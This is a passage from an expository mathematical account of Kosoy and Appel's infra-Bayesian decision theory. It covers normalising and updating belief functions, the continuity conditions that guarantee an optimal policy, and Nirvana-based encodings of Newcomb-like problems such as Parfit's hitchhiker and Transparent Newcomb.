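$$\inf_\pi E_{\Theta(\pi)}(0) = 0, \qquad \inf_\pi E_{\Theta(\pi)}(1) = 1.$$

He called the new version a repair and said he no longer knew what he had been thinking when he used the maximum. The new condition comes from describing a hypothesis differently, as a single set that covers both the agent's policy and the resulting history and places no restriction on the policy. The adversary can then choose the policy too, so a sure payoff is worth the lowest value that any policy gives it. The new condition is ordinary endpoint normalisation for this combined set. Appel considers it inessential because the theory also works with combined sets that are not normalised.

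Using the minimum doesn't solve the problem with mixtures. Two hypotheses that give a sure 1 the values (1, 2) and (2, 1) both satisfy the new condition, but their even mixture violates it by giving a sure 1 the value 1.5 under both policies. The new condition also makes the scale depend on the policy with the lowest weight instead of the highest. In the example with policy C, the agent would multiply hypothesis 1 by five whether or not C was available, but adding a policy with a weight of 0.1 would change the scale.

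The new condition also does not by itself keep values at or below 1. In the lender example, after the loan, it would scale values so that a sure 1 is worth 1 under the defaulting policy and 5 under the repaying one. If the theory separately caps values at 1, as one version does, a sure 1 must be worth exactly 1 under every policy. If the lender never lends to defaulters, both minima are 0 after the loan, so the new condition cannot set a scale, although the old one can.

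### Updating on a history

To update on an observed finite history $h$, the agent needs a payoff function $g$ for histories that do not begin with $h$, as it did for a single set. It also needs to know its own policy on those histories, because what would have happened there depends on what it would have done. Kosoy and Appel treat this as a theoretical ideal and accept that real agents do not know their whole policy.

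Let $\sigma$ be the agent's policy everywhere except after $h$, and let $\sigma\pi$ be the full policy that follows $\sigma$ elsewhere and $\pi$ after $h$. Write $f_h g$ for the payoff function that equals $f$ on histories beginning with $h$ and $g$ on all others. The scaling term is the best value the agent could still have minus the worst:

$$P_g(h) = \max_\pi E_{\Theta(\sigma\pi)}(1_h g) - \min_\pi E_{\Theta(\sigma\pi)}(0_h g).$$

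Call the second term $\beta_h$. For each continuation $\pi$, the update takes the pairs in $\Theta(\sigma\pi)$ and applies the map

$$(m,b) \mapsto \frac{1}{P_g(h)}\left(m|_h,\; b + m(0_h g) - \beta_h\right),$$

where $m|_h$ is the part of $m$ on histories beginning with $h$. Both $P_g(h)$ and $\beta_h$ are the same for every continuation, so the agent ranks continuations as it ranked the complete policies before.

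The proof in *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* treats the raw update separately from the rescaling that follows it. The raw update preserves every condition except normalisation, which the rescaling then restores, provided the scaling term is not 0. Since $g$ is at most 1, the raw update raises $b$ by no more than it lowers $\lambda$, so $\lambda + b$ never increases and the shared bound on minimal points still holds. Updating and cutting histories short give the same result in either order, which helps to keep the sets for partial and full policies consistent.

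To illustrate the scaling, suppose the lender also turns away half of all applicants at random. The chance of a loan is now 0.5 for an agent who would repay and 0.1 for one who would default. The table gives the value of each of the two policies for three possible refusal payoffs.

| Payoff without a loan | Default, before | Repay, before | $P_g(h)$ | Default, after | Repay, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
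| 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

When a refusal yields 0.5, the agent does better if its policy is to default, because it loses little if it gets no loan. The two policies are equally good when a refusal yields 0.4. In all three rows, $P_g(h)$ is the higher of the two chances of getting the loan. This holds whenever each continuation has one probability distribution and $g$ is constant. With a single ordinary environment, $P_g(h)$ is again the probability of $h$.

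In other cases, $P_g(h)$ is positive even though $h$ is impossible. For example, a second lender never lends but gives a consolation prize worth 0.5 to any applicant who would have repaid. The loan has probability 0 under both policies, but the best value is still 0.5 and the worst is 0, so $P_g(h) = 0.5$. After the update, repaying has value 1 and defaulting has value 0 under this hypothesis, whatever the payoffs in the histories with a loan.

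If Kosoy and Appel's agent started with both lenders in its prior and then received a loan, it would therefore keep the second lender in its calculations, whereas a Bayesian would discard it. The second lender would still count in favour of repaying, because the prize was part of the reason the plan to repay was worth more at the start.

When the agent updates a mixture, it multiplies each prior weight $\zeta_i$ by that hypothesis's scaling term, as it did with infradistributions. Here it may also have to rescale the result. Suppose the second hypothesis is instead a perverse lender, who lends with probability 0.5 to an agent who would default and 0.1 to one who would repay, and suppose a refusal is worth 0. Both lenders have a scaling term of 0.5, so an even prior stays even. After the update, the first hypothesis gives a sure 1 a value of 0.2 if the agent's policy is to default and 1 if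 it is to repay. The second gives the reverse, so the mixture gives 0.6 under both policies. Updating the original mixture directly gives 1, because both policies have an average chance of 0.3 of getting the loan, so the mixture's scaling term is 0.3. Dividing the first result by 0.6 makes the two calculations agree.

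## Continuity across policies and the existence of a best policy

The normalisation condition for belief functions uses the highest value that any policy gives a sure payoff of 1. An agent that acts forever has infinitely many policies, so there may be no highest value, just as there is no largest number below 1. The same problem arises when the agent has to pick the policy with the highest value for its own payoff function. Kosoy and Appel deal with both problems by limiting how much the adversary's options can differ between similar policies.

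### The distance between two policies

Kosoy and Appel call two policies close if they act alike for a long time. The distance between them is

$$d(\pi, \pi') = \gamma^{t},$$

where $t$ is the length of the shortest history after which they act differently, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policies first differ after 50 rounds, the distance is about 0.005.

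If the agent has finitely many actions and observations in each round, the policies form a compact space. In any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many share a first action, infinitely many of those respond in the same way to each possible first observation, and so on. Picking one policy from each successive group gives a subsequence whose members agree for more and more rounds, so it converges.

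A continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum, so a best policy exists if a policy's value varies continuously with the policy. The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* shows this continuity for one ordinary environment and a discounted payoff. There are finitely many histories of the first $N$ rounds, and the probability of each is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. As one policy approaches another, these products converge. The remaining rounds contribute very little to the value when $N$ is large.

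With one environment, the best policy need not be randomised, because a randomised policy's value is an average of the values of the deterministic policies it mixes. Against an adversary, randomising can do better than any deterministic policy. In the weather example, tossing a fair coin to decide which way to bet has a value of 0.5, more than either bet alone. Kosoy and Appel allow only deterministic policies, but a theorist can add an action such as "let a coin decide" and treat the toss as part of the environment.

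### Limiting the adversary's response

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For example, the intervals from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.6 have a Hausdorff distance of 0.1, because 0.2 is 0.1 away from the second interval and no point in either interval is further from the other.

Hausdorff continuity requires that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a time $n$ such that, if two policies agree for the first $n$ rounds, their sets of a-measures are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. If the agent changes its policy only in late rounds, each option the adversary had under the old policy must have a close counterpart under the new one. The distance between a-measures gives little weight to differences that appear late in a history.

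This requirement would fail for almost every hypothesis if it applied to the complete sets, because upper completion adds pairs with arbitrarily large weights on histories that the policy can produce. Suppose two policies agree for 50 rounds and then always act differently. The first policy's set contains a pair with weight 1,000 on histories that the second cannot produce. Moving this pair into the second policy's set requires moving each unit of weight a distance of about 0.005, or about 5 in total. For a weight of 1,000,000, the total is about 5,000. Since the weights are unbounded, the Hausdorff distance is infinite however late the policies diverge.

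Kosoy and Appel therefore compare only the pairs for which $\lambda + b$ is at most a fixed bound, set high enough to keep every minimal point. No values change, because the minimal points determine them. If the bound is 2, moving the weight in the example gives a distance of at most about 0.01. An equivalent version keeps the large weights but permits a distance of $\varepsilon(1+\lambda)$, which grows with the weight.

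Any set of ordinary environments meets the continuity condition. If two policies agree for the first $n$ rounds, each environment produces the same probabilities over those rounds under both policies. The adversary can therefore keep the same environment when the policy changes, and the resulting distributions over histories are at most $\gamma^n$ apart. Only environments that respond to the agent's policy other than through its actions can break the condition.

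### Newcomb's problem, repeated

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box or take both it and an open box. The open box always contains a prize worth 0.1. A predictor has put a prize worth 0.9 in the closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is always right, an agent whose policy is to take only the closed box gets 0.9, and an agent whose policy is to take both gets 0.1.

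Now suppose the agent faces the boxes in every round. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Kosoy and Appel compare two predictors. One fills the closed box if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, including the current one. The other fills it only if the agent will take one box forever. The table gives the values of policies that take one box until a certain round and both boxes from then on.

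| First round of taking both | Predictor looks 100 rounds ahead | Predictor requires one box forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 110 | 0.586 | 0.000 |
| 150 | 0.895 | 0.000 |
| Never | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The first predictor satisfies Hausdorff continuity. A change of policy in round 1,000,000 affects no box before round 999,901. If two policies agree for the first 144 rounds, the predictor fills the same boxes in the first 45 rounds, and all rounds after round 45 together make up less than 0.01 of the payoff scale.

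The second predictor violates the condition. The later the agent first takes both boxes, the closer its policy is to always taking one box. But if the agent ever takes both, however late, the closed box is empty in the first round. The values in the last column therefore approach 0, then jump to 0.9 when the agent never takes both.

A predictor may examine the whole policy and still satisfy the condition, as long as very late choices have little effect on what it does now. For example, it could check the agent's future choices one round at a time, with a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step, and fill the box if it has found no exception when it stops. It reaches a choice 500 rounds ahead with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, so changing that choice can hardly affect whether the current box is filled.

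### When there is no best policy

The agent still has a best policy when the predictor requires one box forever, because the value jumps up at the limit, but a downward jump can leave the agent without one. Suppose an agent can press a button in any round, and a predictor immediately rewards it according to when it will first press. The agent receives $1 - 1/n$ if it will first press in round $n$, and 0 if it will never press.

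Pressing first in round 10 is worth 0.9, pressing first in round 100 is worth 0.99, and each further round of delay raises the value slightly. These policies converge to never pressing, which is worth 0. No policy is best, since every policy that presses the button is worse than one that presses it a round later. The agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes by committing to a late enough round. But an agent that reconsiders in each round, and always prefers to wait once more, never presses.

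The maximum in the normalisation condition can fail to exist in the same way. Suppose that, instead of paying the agent, the predictor admits it to a game with probability $1 - 1/n$ if its policy first presses in round $n$, and never admits it if its policy never presses. As with the lender, we keep only the histories in which the agent gets in. A sure payoff of 1 on these histories is worth the policy's probability of admission, which can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it.

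### Why a best policy exists under the condition

Kosoy and Appel prove that for every belief function that meets their conditions and every continuous payoff function, some policy has the highest value. Let $V(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$, and let policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ converge to $\pi$. The proof separately rules out a downward jump and an upward jump in $V$ at $\pi$.

By Hausdorff continuity, when $n$ is large, the set for $\pi_n$ contains a pair close to the one the adversary would use against $\pi$, and the two pairs give the payoff function nearly the same value. The adversary can therefore hold the agent to roughly $V(\pi)$ under $\pi_n$ as well, so the values $V(\pi_n)$ cannot stay above $V(\pi)$ by a fixed amount. This argument fails in the button example because an agent that never presses gets 0, but the adversary has no similar option against an agent that will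 press in round 100.

The pairs that the adversary would use against $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ share a bound on $\lambda$ and $b$, so some subsequence of them converges, and we can choose one along which the values approach their lowest limit. By Hausdorff continuity, the limiting pair belongs to the set for $\pi$. The adversary can therefore use it against $\pi$, so $V(\pi)$ is no higher than this lowest limit.

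The value is therefore continuous, and it has a maximum because the space of policies is compact. The best policies form a closed set, so a limit of best policies is also a best policy. The theorem guarantees that, for a sure payoff of 1, some policy reaches the maximum in the normalisation condition. The minimum for a sure payoff of 0 exists for the same reason.

The theorem also allows the payoff function to vary continuously with the policy. If the payoff functions of two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the difference changes the value of either policy by at most $\varepsilon$ times the bound on $\lambda$. Kosoy and Appel need only a fixed payoff function here, but Appel thought the general version might one day help with agents that learn their utility function over time.

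### Finite and infinite horizons

We can describe a belief function by giving either a set for each full policy or a set for each stub, a partial policy that stops after a finite time. To get a stub's set from the sets for full policies, we cut histories short and add mixtures and limits, as before. To go back, we include an a-measure in a full policy's set exactly when every shortened version of it belongs to the set for the corresponding stub. We include all such a-measures because no observation made in finite time could rule any of them out.

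Kosoy and Appel prove that if either description meets its version of their conditions, it determines the other uniquely, and converting it to the other and back leaves it unchanged. The proof relies on Hausdorff continuity, and the predictor that requires one box forever illustrates why. For every $n$, the stub that takes one box for the first $n$ rounds can be completed by a policy that takes both boxes later, so the stub's set contains a history in which the closed box is empty for all $n$ rounds.

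When we rebuild the set for taking one box forever, we must therefore include the history in which the closed box is always empty, although the predictor would never produce it. The value of taking one box forever falls from 0.9 to 0, so taking both boxes from the start becomes the best policy, with a value of 0.1. With the predictor that looks 100 rounds ahead, a late exception can empty only the last 99 boxes of the stub. Any particular box is full once $n$ is large enough, so rebuilding adds no such history.

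Updating keeps the two descriptions consistent, but the proof must again handle large weights. After the agent observes a history $h$, a pair in the updated set may come from an original pair with a very large weight on histories that do not begin with $h$. In *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, Appel replaces such a pair with one that has a bounded weight and gives the same result after the update. Sequences of these replacements have convergent subsequences, which the proof needs to pass from stubs to full policies. The update also preserves Hausdorff continuity, so the agent still has a best way to continue after $h$.

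### Why normalisation comes last in the proof

A sure payoff of 1 has a value under each stub and each full policy, and both descriptions must give the same scale. When Kosoy and Appel start from the stubs, they establish this only after proving Hausdorff continuity and showing that the stubs and full policies fit together.

Suppose the highest value of a sure 1 over all stubs is 1. Then the highest value over full policies is no lower. If every full policy gave a sure 1 a value of at most 0.9, each would have a pair with $\lambda + b$ at most 0.9. Cutting histories short preserves $\lambda$ and $b$, so every stub would also have such a pair, and the highest value over stubs would be at most 0.9, which contradicts the assumption.

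The other direction needs continuity. Suppose a sure 1 had a value of 1.1 under some full policy. By Hausdorff continuity, there is a time such that a sure 1 has a value of at least 1.05 under every policy that agrees with the original up to then. Cutting the original policy off at that time gives a stub. Because the descriptions are consistent with one another, every minimal point in the stub's set is a mixture of shortened pairs from these policies, so a sure 1 also has a value of at least 1.05 under the stub. This contradicts the assumption that its value is at most 1 under every stub.

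Without continuity, stubs and full policies can give different scales. Suppose a sure 1 is worth 1 if the agent will take one box forever and 0.2 otherwise. Every stub has a completion that takes both boxes at some point, and a stub is worth as much as its worst completion, so a sure 1 is worth 0.2 under every stub. Normalising from the stubs would therefore multiply all values by five, while normalising from the full policies would leave them unchanged.

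### Sets of environments that respond to the policy

Hausdorff continuity is a condition on sets of a-measures, but theorists usually start with a set $S$ of environments. These environments may respond to the agent's whole policy, as the lender does, and may include predictors that make mistakes.

The condition to check is that $S$ has a uniform modulus of continuity. For any round and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there must be a time $n$ such that two policies that agree until $n$ lead to observation probabilities within $\varepsilon$ of each other in that round, in every environment in $S$. Kosoy and Appel prove that $S$ then always gives a valid belief function $\Theta$, and that for every continuous payoff function $f$,

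$$\arg\max_\pi \inf_{e \in S} E_{\pi, e}[f] = \arg\max_\pi E_{\Theta(\pi)}(f).$$

The left side contains the policies with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the environments, and the right side contains the agent's best policies under the belief function. If $S$ has only one environment, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff at the start. This matches updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

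To see why a uniform modulus is enough, suppose the agent changes its policy only at a late time and the adversary keeps the same environment. If the observation probabilities change by at most 0.0002 in each of the first 45 rounds, the distribution over those rounds changes by at most 0.009. With a discount factor of 0.9, the remaining rounds account for less than 0.01 of the payoff scale, so the expected payoff changes by less than 0.02. The same bound holds for every environment in $S$.

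A finite set of continuous environments always has a uniform modulus, but an infinite set may not. Let $S$ contain, for every positive whole number $k$, a predictor that looks $k$ rounds ahead. Each predictor satisfies the continuity condition on its own. But if the agent takes one box until round 1,000 and both afterwards, the adversary can choose $k = 1{,}000$ and leave every closed box empty. However late the agent first takes both boxes, the adversary can pick a predictor that looks far enough ahead to find that round. The agent therefore faces the same jump as with the predictor that requires one box forever.

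### Are distant choices always weak influences?

Kosoy and Appel regard the assumption as fairly natural. They interpret it as the claim that an agent can learn how such an environment works by committing itself for a limited time rather than forever. The assumption also suits predictors that simulate the agent, since any chance of error at each step makes very distant choices hard to predict.

However, a predictor that reads the agent's program can easily distinguish one that always takes one box from one that does so until round 1,000,000, without simulating every round, and could reward only the first. No predictor could do this for every program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever perform a given action. But a predictor could do it for simple programs and refuse to fill the box whenever it was unsure. It is therefore possible to require permanent good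 conduct, and the theory excludes such requirements even when, as in the repeated Newcomb problem, the agent would have a best policy.

One way to bring such a case back into the theory is to replace "forever" with a very long time. A predictor that looks 1,000,000 rounds ahead satisfies the condition, since continuity doesn't limit how far ahead it may look. The agent then has a best policy, but it must decide what to do in rounds far beyond those it cares about. With a discount factor of 0.9, payoffs after round 45 hardly matter to it, yet if it plans to take both boxes in round 900,000, the closed boxes in the first 45 rounds will be empty.

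## Infinite or maximal reward for contradicting a prediction

The lender and the Newcomb predictors respond to the agent's whole policy. Ordinary environments, which respond only to the actions the agent has taken, are a better starting point for practical algorithms. Kosoy and Appel therefore looked for a way to describe a predictor using a set of ordinary environments. They added an imaginary observation, Nirvana, which occurs when the agent contradicts a prediction built into the environment and carries infinite or maximal reward.

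### Building the prediction into the environment

Our example is a single round of Newcomb's problem in which a full closed box is worth 0.9 and the open box 0.1. We write down one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. The closed box is full if the predicted policy is to take one box and empty if it is to take both. In each environment, any departure from the predicted policy leads to Nirvana, with reward $N$.

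| Agent's policy | Built-in policy: one box | Built-in policy: both | Worst case if $N \geq 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.9 | $N$ | 0.9 |
| Take both | $N$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column matches the original problem. Neither environment responds to the agent's policy, but the adversary sees that policy before choosing between them, and a wrong prediction would give the agent $N$. Diffractor and Vanessa describe the adversary's choice as a channel through which the policy can influence the environment.

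The construction also covers predictors that make mistakes, which examine the built-in policy and sometimes misread it. A misreading doesn't lead to Nirvana, which occurs only if the agent departs from the policy itself.

### Infinite reward

Kosoy and Appel first let Nirvana end the history with an infinite reward. Any chance of Nirvana, however small, then makes the expected payoff infinite, so the adversary considers only the a-measures that rule it out:

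$$E_{\Theta(\pi)}(f) = \inf \left\{\, m(f) + b \;:\; (m,b) \in \Theta(\pi),\; m(\text{Nirvana}) = 0 \,\right\}.$$

Nirvana's reward lies outside the range from 0 to 1, but all other payoffs lie within it. The normalisation condition for belief functions uses the same infimum, so Nirvana does not affect it either.

This works only if the adversary can always avoid Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel therefore require every policy's set to contain at least one a-measure that gives Nirvana probability 0. Without one, the infimum would run over an empty set and equal infinity, and the agent would give up everything else for a reward it never receives. In Newcomb's problem, the environment in which the prediction is correct meets this requirement.

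### Reward 1

We can keep Nirvana inside the range by giving the agent a reward of 1 in every round after it contradicts the prediction. The payoff function stays continuous, but a late contradiction then adds very little to the payoff.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the predictor fills the closed box if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. If the agent always takes one box, the adversary can choose an environment whose built-in policy first takes both boxes in round 100. The first 100 closed boxes are then empty, and the agent contradicts the prediction only in round 100. The rewards from then on make up about 0.00003 of the payoff scale, so always taking one box is worth about 0.00003 instead of 0.9. The agent therefore prefers always taking both boxes, which is still worth 0.1.

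A more patient agent does not have this problem. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the rounds from 100 onwards make up 99 per cent of the payoff scale, and the adversary does better by predicting correctly. But the problem can return if the predictor looks further ahead as the agent becomes more patient.

Another version gives the whole history a payoff of 1 if it ever reaches Nirvana. The adversary then gains nothing by delaying the contradiction, and always taking one box is worth 0.9 again. However, this payoff function is only lower semicontinuous, not continuous, because histories that reach Nirvana in later and later rounds all have payoff 1 but can converge to a history that never reaches it and has payoff 0. Kosoy and Appel show that lower expectations extend uniquely to lower semicontinuous functions that are bounded below. They leave open how closely the two versions agree as the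 discount factor approaches 1.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Even a payoff of 1 for the whole history may not deter the adversary if the agent is unlikely to reach the situation in which it would contradict the prediction. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a driver offers a traveller stranded in the desert a lift in return for payment on arrival in town. The driver is good at reading people and takes only travellers who will pay.

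Suppose the driver predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. Reaching town is worth 0.4 to a traveller who pays and 0.5 to one who doesn't, and dying in the desert is worth 0. The policy of paying is worth $0.99 \times 0.4 = 0.396$, and the policy of refusing is worth $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$.

Now build the prediction into the environment:

| Traveller's policy | Built-in policy: pay | Built-in policy: refuse | Worst case, $N = 100$ | Worst case, $N = 1$ |
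|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | $0.01N$ | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | $0.99N$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With $N = 100$, the values match those in the original problem. With $N = 1$, the adversary does better by wrongly predicting that the traveller will refuse to pay. A traveller who would pay then has only a 1 per cent chance of reaching town and contradicting the prediction, so paying is worth 0.01.

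Paying is still the best choice at $N = 1$, but by such a small margin that a small change in the problem leads to the wrong choice. Suppose the traveller can also decline the lift and wait for another car, which is worth 0.05 whatever the driver predicts. Waiting is then worth more than paying in the encoded problem, although paying is worth 0.396 in the original.

To preserve the value of paying, $0.01N$ must be at least 0.396, so $N$ must be at least 39.6. If the driver is right 99.9 per cent of the time, $N$ must be at least 399.6. If the driver is never wrong, no reward is large enough, because a traveller whom the driver expects to refuse never reaches town.

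### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel classify hypotheses by how the outcome may depend on the agent's policy.

- **Causal:** the hypothesis comes from a set of ordinary environments, each with a scale $\lambda$ and a guaranteed payoff $b$. The environments may lead to Nirvana.
- **Pseudocausal:** the hypothesis contains no Nirvana, and the outcome cannot depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability 0. Formally, if an a-measure in $\Theta(\pi)$ gives weight only to histories that $\pi'$ could also produce, it must belong to $\Theta(\pi')$ too.
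- **Acausal:** the hypothesis contains no Nirvana, and the outcome may depend on the policy in any way that the general conditions on belief functions allow.

The hitchhiker problem is pseudocausal if the driver is 99 per cent accurate. A traveller who would refuse to pay then has a 1 per cent chance of reaching town and refusing. This never happens to a traveller who would pay, so the formal condition requires nothing. If the driver is never wrong, a traveller who would refuse certainly dies in the desert. Dying there is also consistent with a policy of paying, so pseudocausality requires this outcome to be in the paying traveller's set. The perfect driver always rescues that traveller, so this version of the problem is acausal but not pseudocausal.

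If Nirvana is infinite, adding it in the right places turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one with the same values. Removing it recovers the original hypothesis.

With a reward of 1, the same guarantee needs a stronger form of pseudocausality. For all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and every payoff function $f$,

$$E_{\Theta(\pi)}(f_{\pi'}) \geq E_{\Theta(\pi')}(f),$$

where $f_{\pi'}$ equals $f$ on histories that $\pi'$ can produce and 1 on all others. The left side is what an agent following $\pi'$ gets if the predictor expects $\pi$, and the right side is what it gets if the prediction is correct. The adversary must never gain from a wrong prediction. The 99 per cent accurate driver breaks this condition, since the left side is 0.01 and the right side 0.396 when the driver wrongly expects a refusal.

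We can restore the guarantee by keeping ordinary payoffs between 0 and some $x$ below 1, which makes Nirvana larger by comparison. If each $\Theta(\pi)$ is a set of probability distributions, adding Nirvana leaves the values of all such payoff functions unchanged when

$$\mu(\text{histories } \pi' \text{ cannot produce}) \;\geq\; x \cdot \inf_{\nu \in \Theta(\pi')} d_{TV}(\mu, \nu)$$

for all $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and every $\mu$ in $\Theta(\pi)$. The left side is the agent's chance of contradicting the prediction. On the right, the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ measures how much the wrong prediction changes what happens. A prediction with large effects must therefore leave the agent a good chance to contradict it.

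| Problem | Chance to contradict a wrong prediction | Largest $x$ allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hitchhiker, driver 99% accurate | 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.0101 |
| Hitchhiker, perfect driver | 0 or 1 | none |

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for money, and on heads it gives the agent a larger sum if the agent would have paid on tails. A wrong prediction can be observed only on tails.

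For the 99 per cent accurate driver, $x = 0.0101$, so Nirvana must be worth 99 times the best ordinary payoff, which is 49.5 when the best payoff is 0.5. This is more than the 39.6 found above because it covers every payoff function with values up to 0.5, including one under which paying costs nothing.

### A prediction the agent cannot contradict

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the large box is full before it chooses. The predictor fills the large box if the agent would take only that box after seeing that it is full. The large box is again worth 0.9 when full, and the other box is worth 0.1. Suppose the predictor is never wrong.

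A policy now specifies an action for each of two situations. The table compares each policy's value in the original problem with its value after we build the predictions into environments.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Original value | Encoded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0.9 | 0 |
| Take one | Take both | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Take both | Take one | 0 | 0 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

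If an agent has the second policy, the adversary can choose the environment whose built-in policy always takes both boxes. The large box is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so an infinite reward for contradiction would not change its payoff of 0.1.

If the predictor instead errs with some small probability $\varepsilon$, the same choice by the adversary leaves the box full with probability $\varepsilon$. When the box is full, the agent takes one box and reaches Nirvana. With infinite reward, the agent's expected payoff in this environment is therefore infinite for every positive $\varepsilon$, but only 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.

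Because of this drop, the result depends on when we close the hypothesis set. Suppose we know only that the error rate is positive and at most 0.01. If we add limits to the set of environments, we admit the perfect predictor with the wrong built-in policy, and the agent's value falls to 0.1. If we first find which Nirvana-free distributions each policy can face and then add limits, the second policy gains only the outcome in which the box is full and the agent takes it. The belief function then has the right values but is still not pseudocausal, so no set of ordinary environments can represent it.

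### Infinitesimal probabilities

Kosoy and Appel repair the encoding by changing what counts as a limit. A surmeasure is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Histories with positive measure must be labelled "possible". A history with measure 0 may also be labelled "possible", and its probability is then treated as infinitesimal, written $0^+$. Because the reward is infinite, the adversary avoids even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana.

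In Transparent Newcomb, the limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks is now an environment where the box is empty with probability 1, but a full box followed by Nirvana is still possible. The adversary avoids this environment and predicts correctly, so the value of the first two policies is 0.9 again.

To make this the limit, Kosoy and Appel define the distance between two a-measures $(m_1, b_1)$ and $(m_2, b_2)$ as

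$$\max\left( d(m_1, m_2) + |b_1 - b_2|,\; \gamma^t \right).$$

Here $d$ is the usual distance between measures, and $t$ is the length of the shortest history ending in Nirvana that is possible under one measure and impossible under the other. If there is no such history, the second term is 0. When $\gamma = 0.9$ and $t = 1$, the distance is at least 0.9 however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. A-measures that all allow Nirvana at the end of a particular history therefore cannot converge to an a-measure that rules it out there. Kosoy and Appel prove that adding the missing limits under this distance gives exactly the surmeasures. Every acausal hypothesis then corresponds to a set of environments with infinitesimal probabilities, and removing Nirvana recovers the hypothesis.

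The repair depends on infinite reward because an infinitesimal chance of a reward of 1 would not deter the adversary. A theorist who prefers a reward of 1 can work with the acausal hypothesis directly.

With infinite reward, a theorist can also avoid surmeasures by giving the agent a small chance of acting against its intention. If the predictor foresees these slips, it sometimes fills the box for an agent it expects to take both boxes. An agent that intended to take one box then sees a full box, and its intention contradicts the prediction. If the reward were only 1, such a small chance of contradiction would hardly deter the adversary.

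### Normalisation when states are hidden

In later work, Kosoy and Appel describe many hypotheses as processes with hidden states. Each process starts from an infradistribution over states. After each action, a transition rule gives the possible next observations and states, either as a set of probability distributions or as a more general inframeasure. They call this an infra-POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning, in which each transition is a single distribution. Running every policy through the process gives a belief function.

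If every transition is crisp, meaning that it is a set of probability distributions, the belief function is causal and normalised. Each transition assigns a sure payoff $c$ the value $c$. The value is therefore $c$ in every state the agent might reach after one round, and the transition into those states also gives $c$. By induction, the value is $c$ over any number of rounds. The starting infradistribution keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so under every policy a sure payoff of 0 has value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has value 1. Both versions of the normalisation condition for belief functions then hold.

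More general transitions may raise the value of a sure payoff but not lower it. If they also meet certain continuity conditions, the belief function is pseudocausal and satisfies all the other requirements, but it may not be normalised. Suppose a transition gives the agent the maximal payoff of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise continues as usual. A sure payoff of $c$ is then worth $0.5 + 0.5c$. If this happens only in the first round, a sure 0 is worth 0.5 and a sure 1 is worth 1, and rescaling maps these values back to 0 and 1. If it happens in every round, a sure 0 is worth $1 - 0.5^n$ after $n$ rounds. In the limit every payoff is worth 1, so rescaling would require dividing by zero.

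Transitions of this kind arise naturally from pseudocausal hypotheses. Let the hidden state be a complete history that the adversary chooses in advance. If the agent's action matches this history, the agent receives the next observation in it. Otherwise, the transition assigns the value 1 to every payoff function, even the constant function 0.

Adding a Nirvana state turns this into a crisp process. When the agent's action disagrees with the chosen history, the process moves to Nirvana and stays there. This transition is an ordinary probability distribution, so it preserves constants. The payoff function now assigns the reward of 1 to every history that reaches Nirvana. The belief function is causal and normalised. Kosoy and Appel prove that each policy has the same value as under the original pseudocausal hypothesis.

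### Why Kosoy and Appel came to prefer reward 1

Kosoy and Appel started with infinite reward because it captures more problems, though they already thought a reward of 1 was mathematically cleaner and a better fit for learning theory. Infinite reward required exceptions throughout the theory. A signed measure with any negative weight on Nirvana would have a value of minus infinity, so upper completion had to leave Nirvana out. When the agent updated, Nirvana on a history it had ruled out would add an infinite amount to the guaranteed payoff, so the update first had to discard a-measures that put weight on Nirvana there. To mix causal hypotheses, they had to remove Nirvana, mix the hypotheses and then put it back.

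Appel later traced much of this trouble to a mismatch in the original theory, which combined infinite reward for a contradiction with payoffs between 0 and 1. Combining hypotheses means intersecting their completed sets of a-measures, and the intersection over all hypotheses represents a contradiction. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every completed set contains the pair $(0,1)$, because no option is worth more than 1. The infimum over the intersection is then 1 for every payoff function, so a contradiction is worth 1. If payoff functions need only be bounded, the intersection is empty and a contradiction is worth infinity, the infimum over the empty set.

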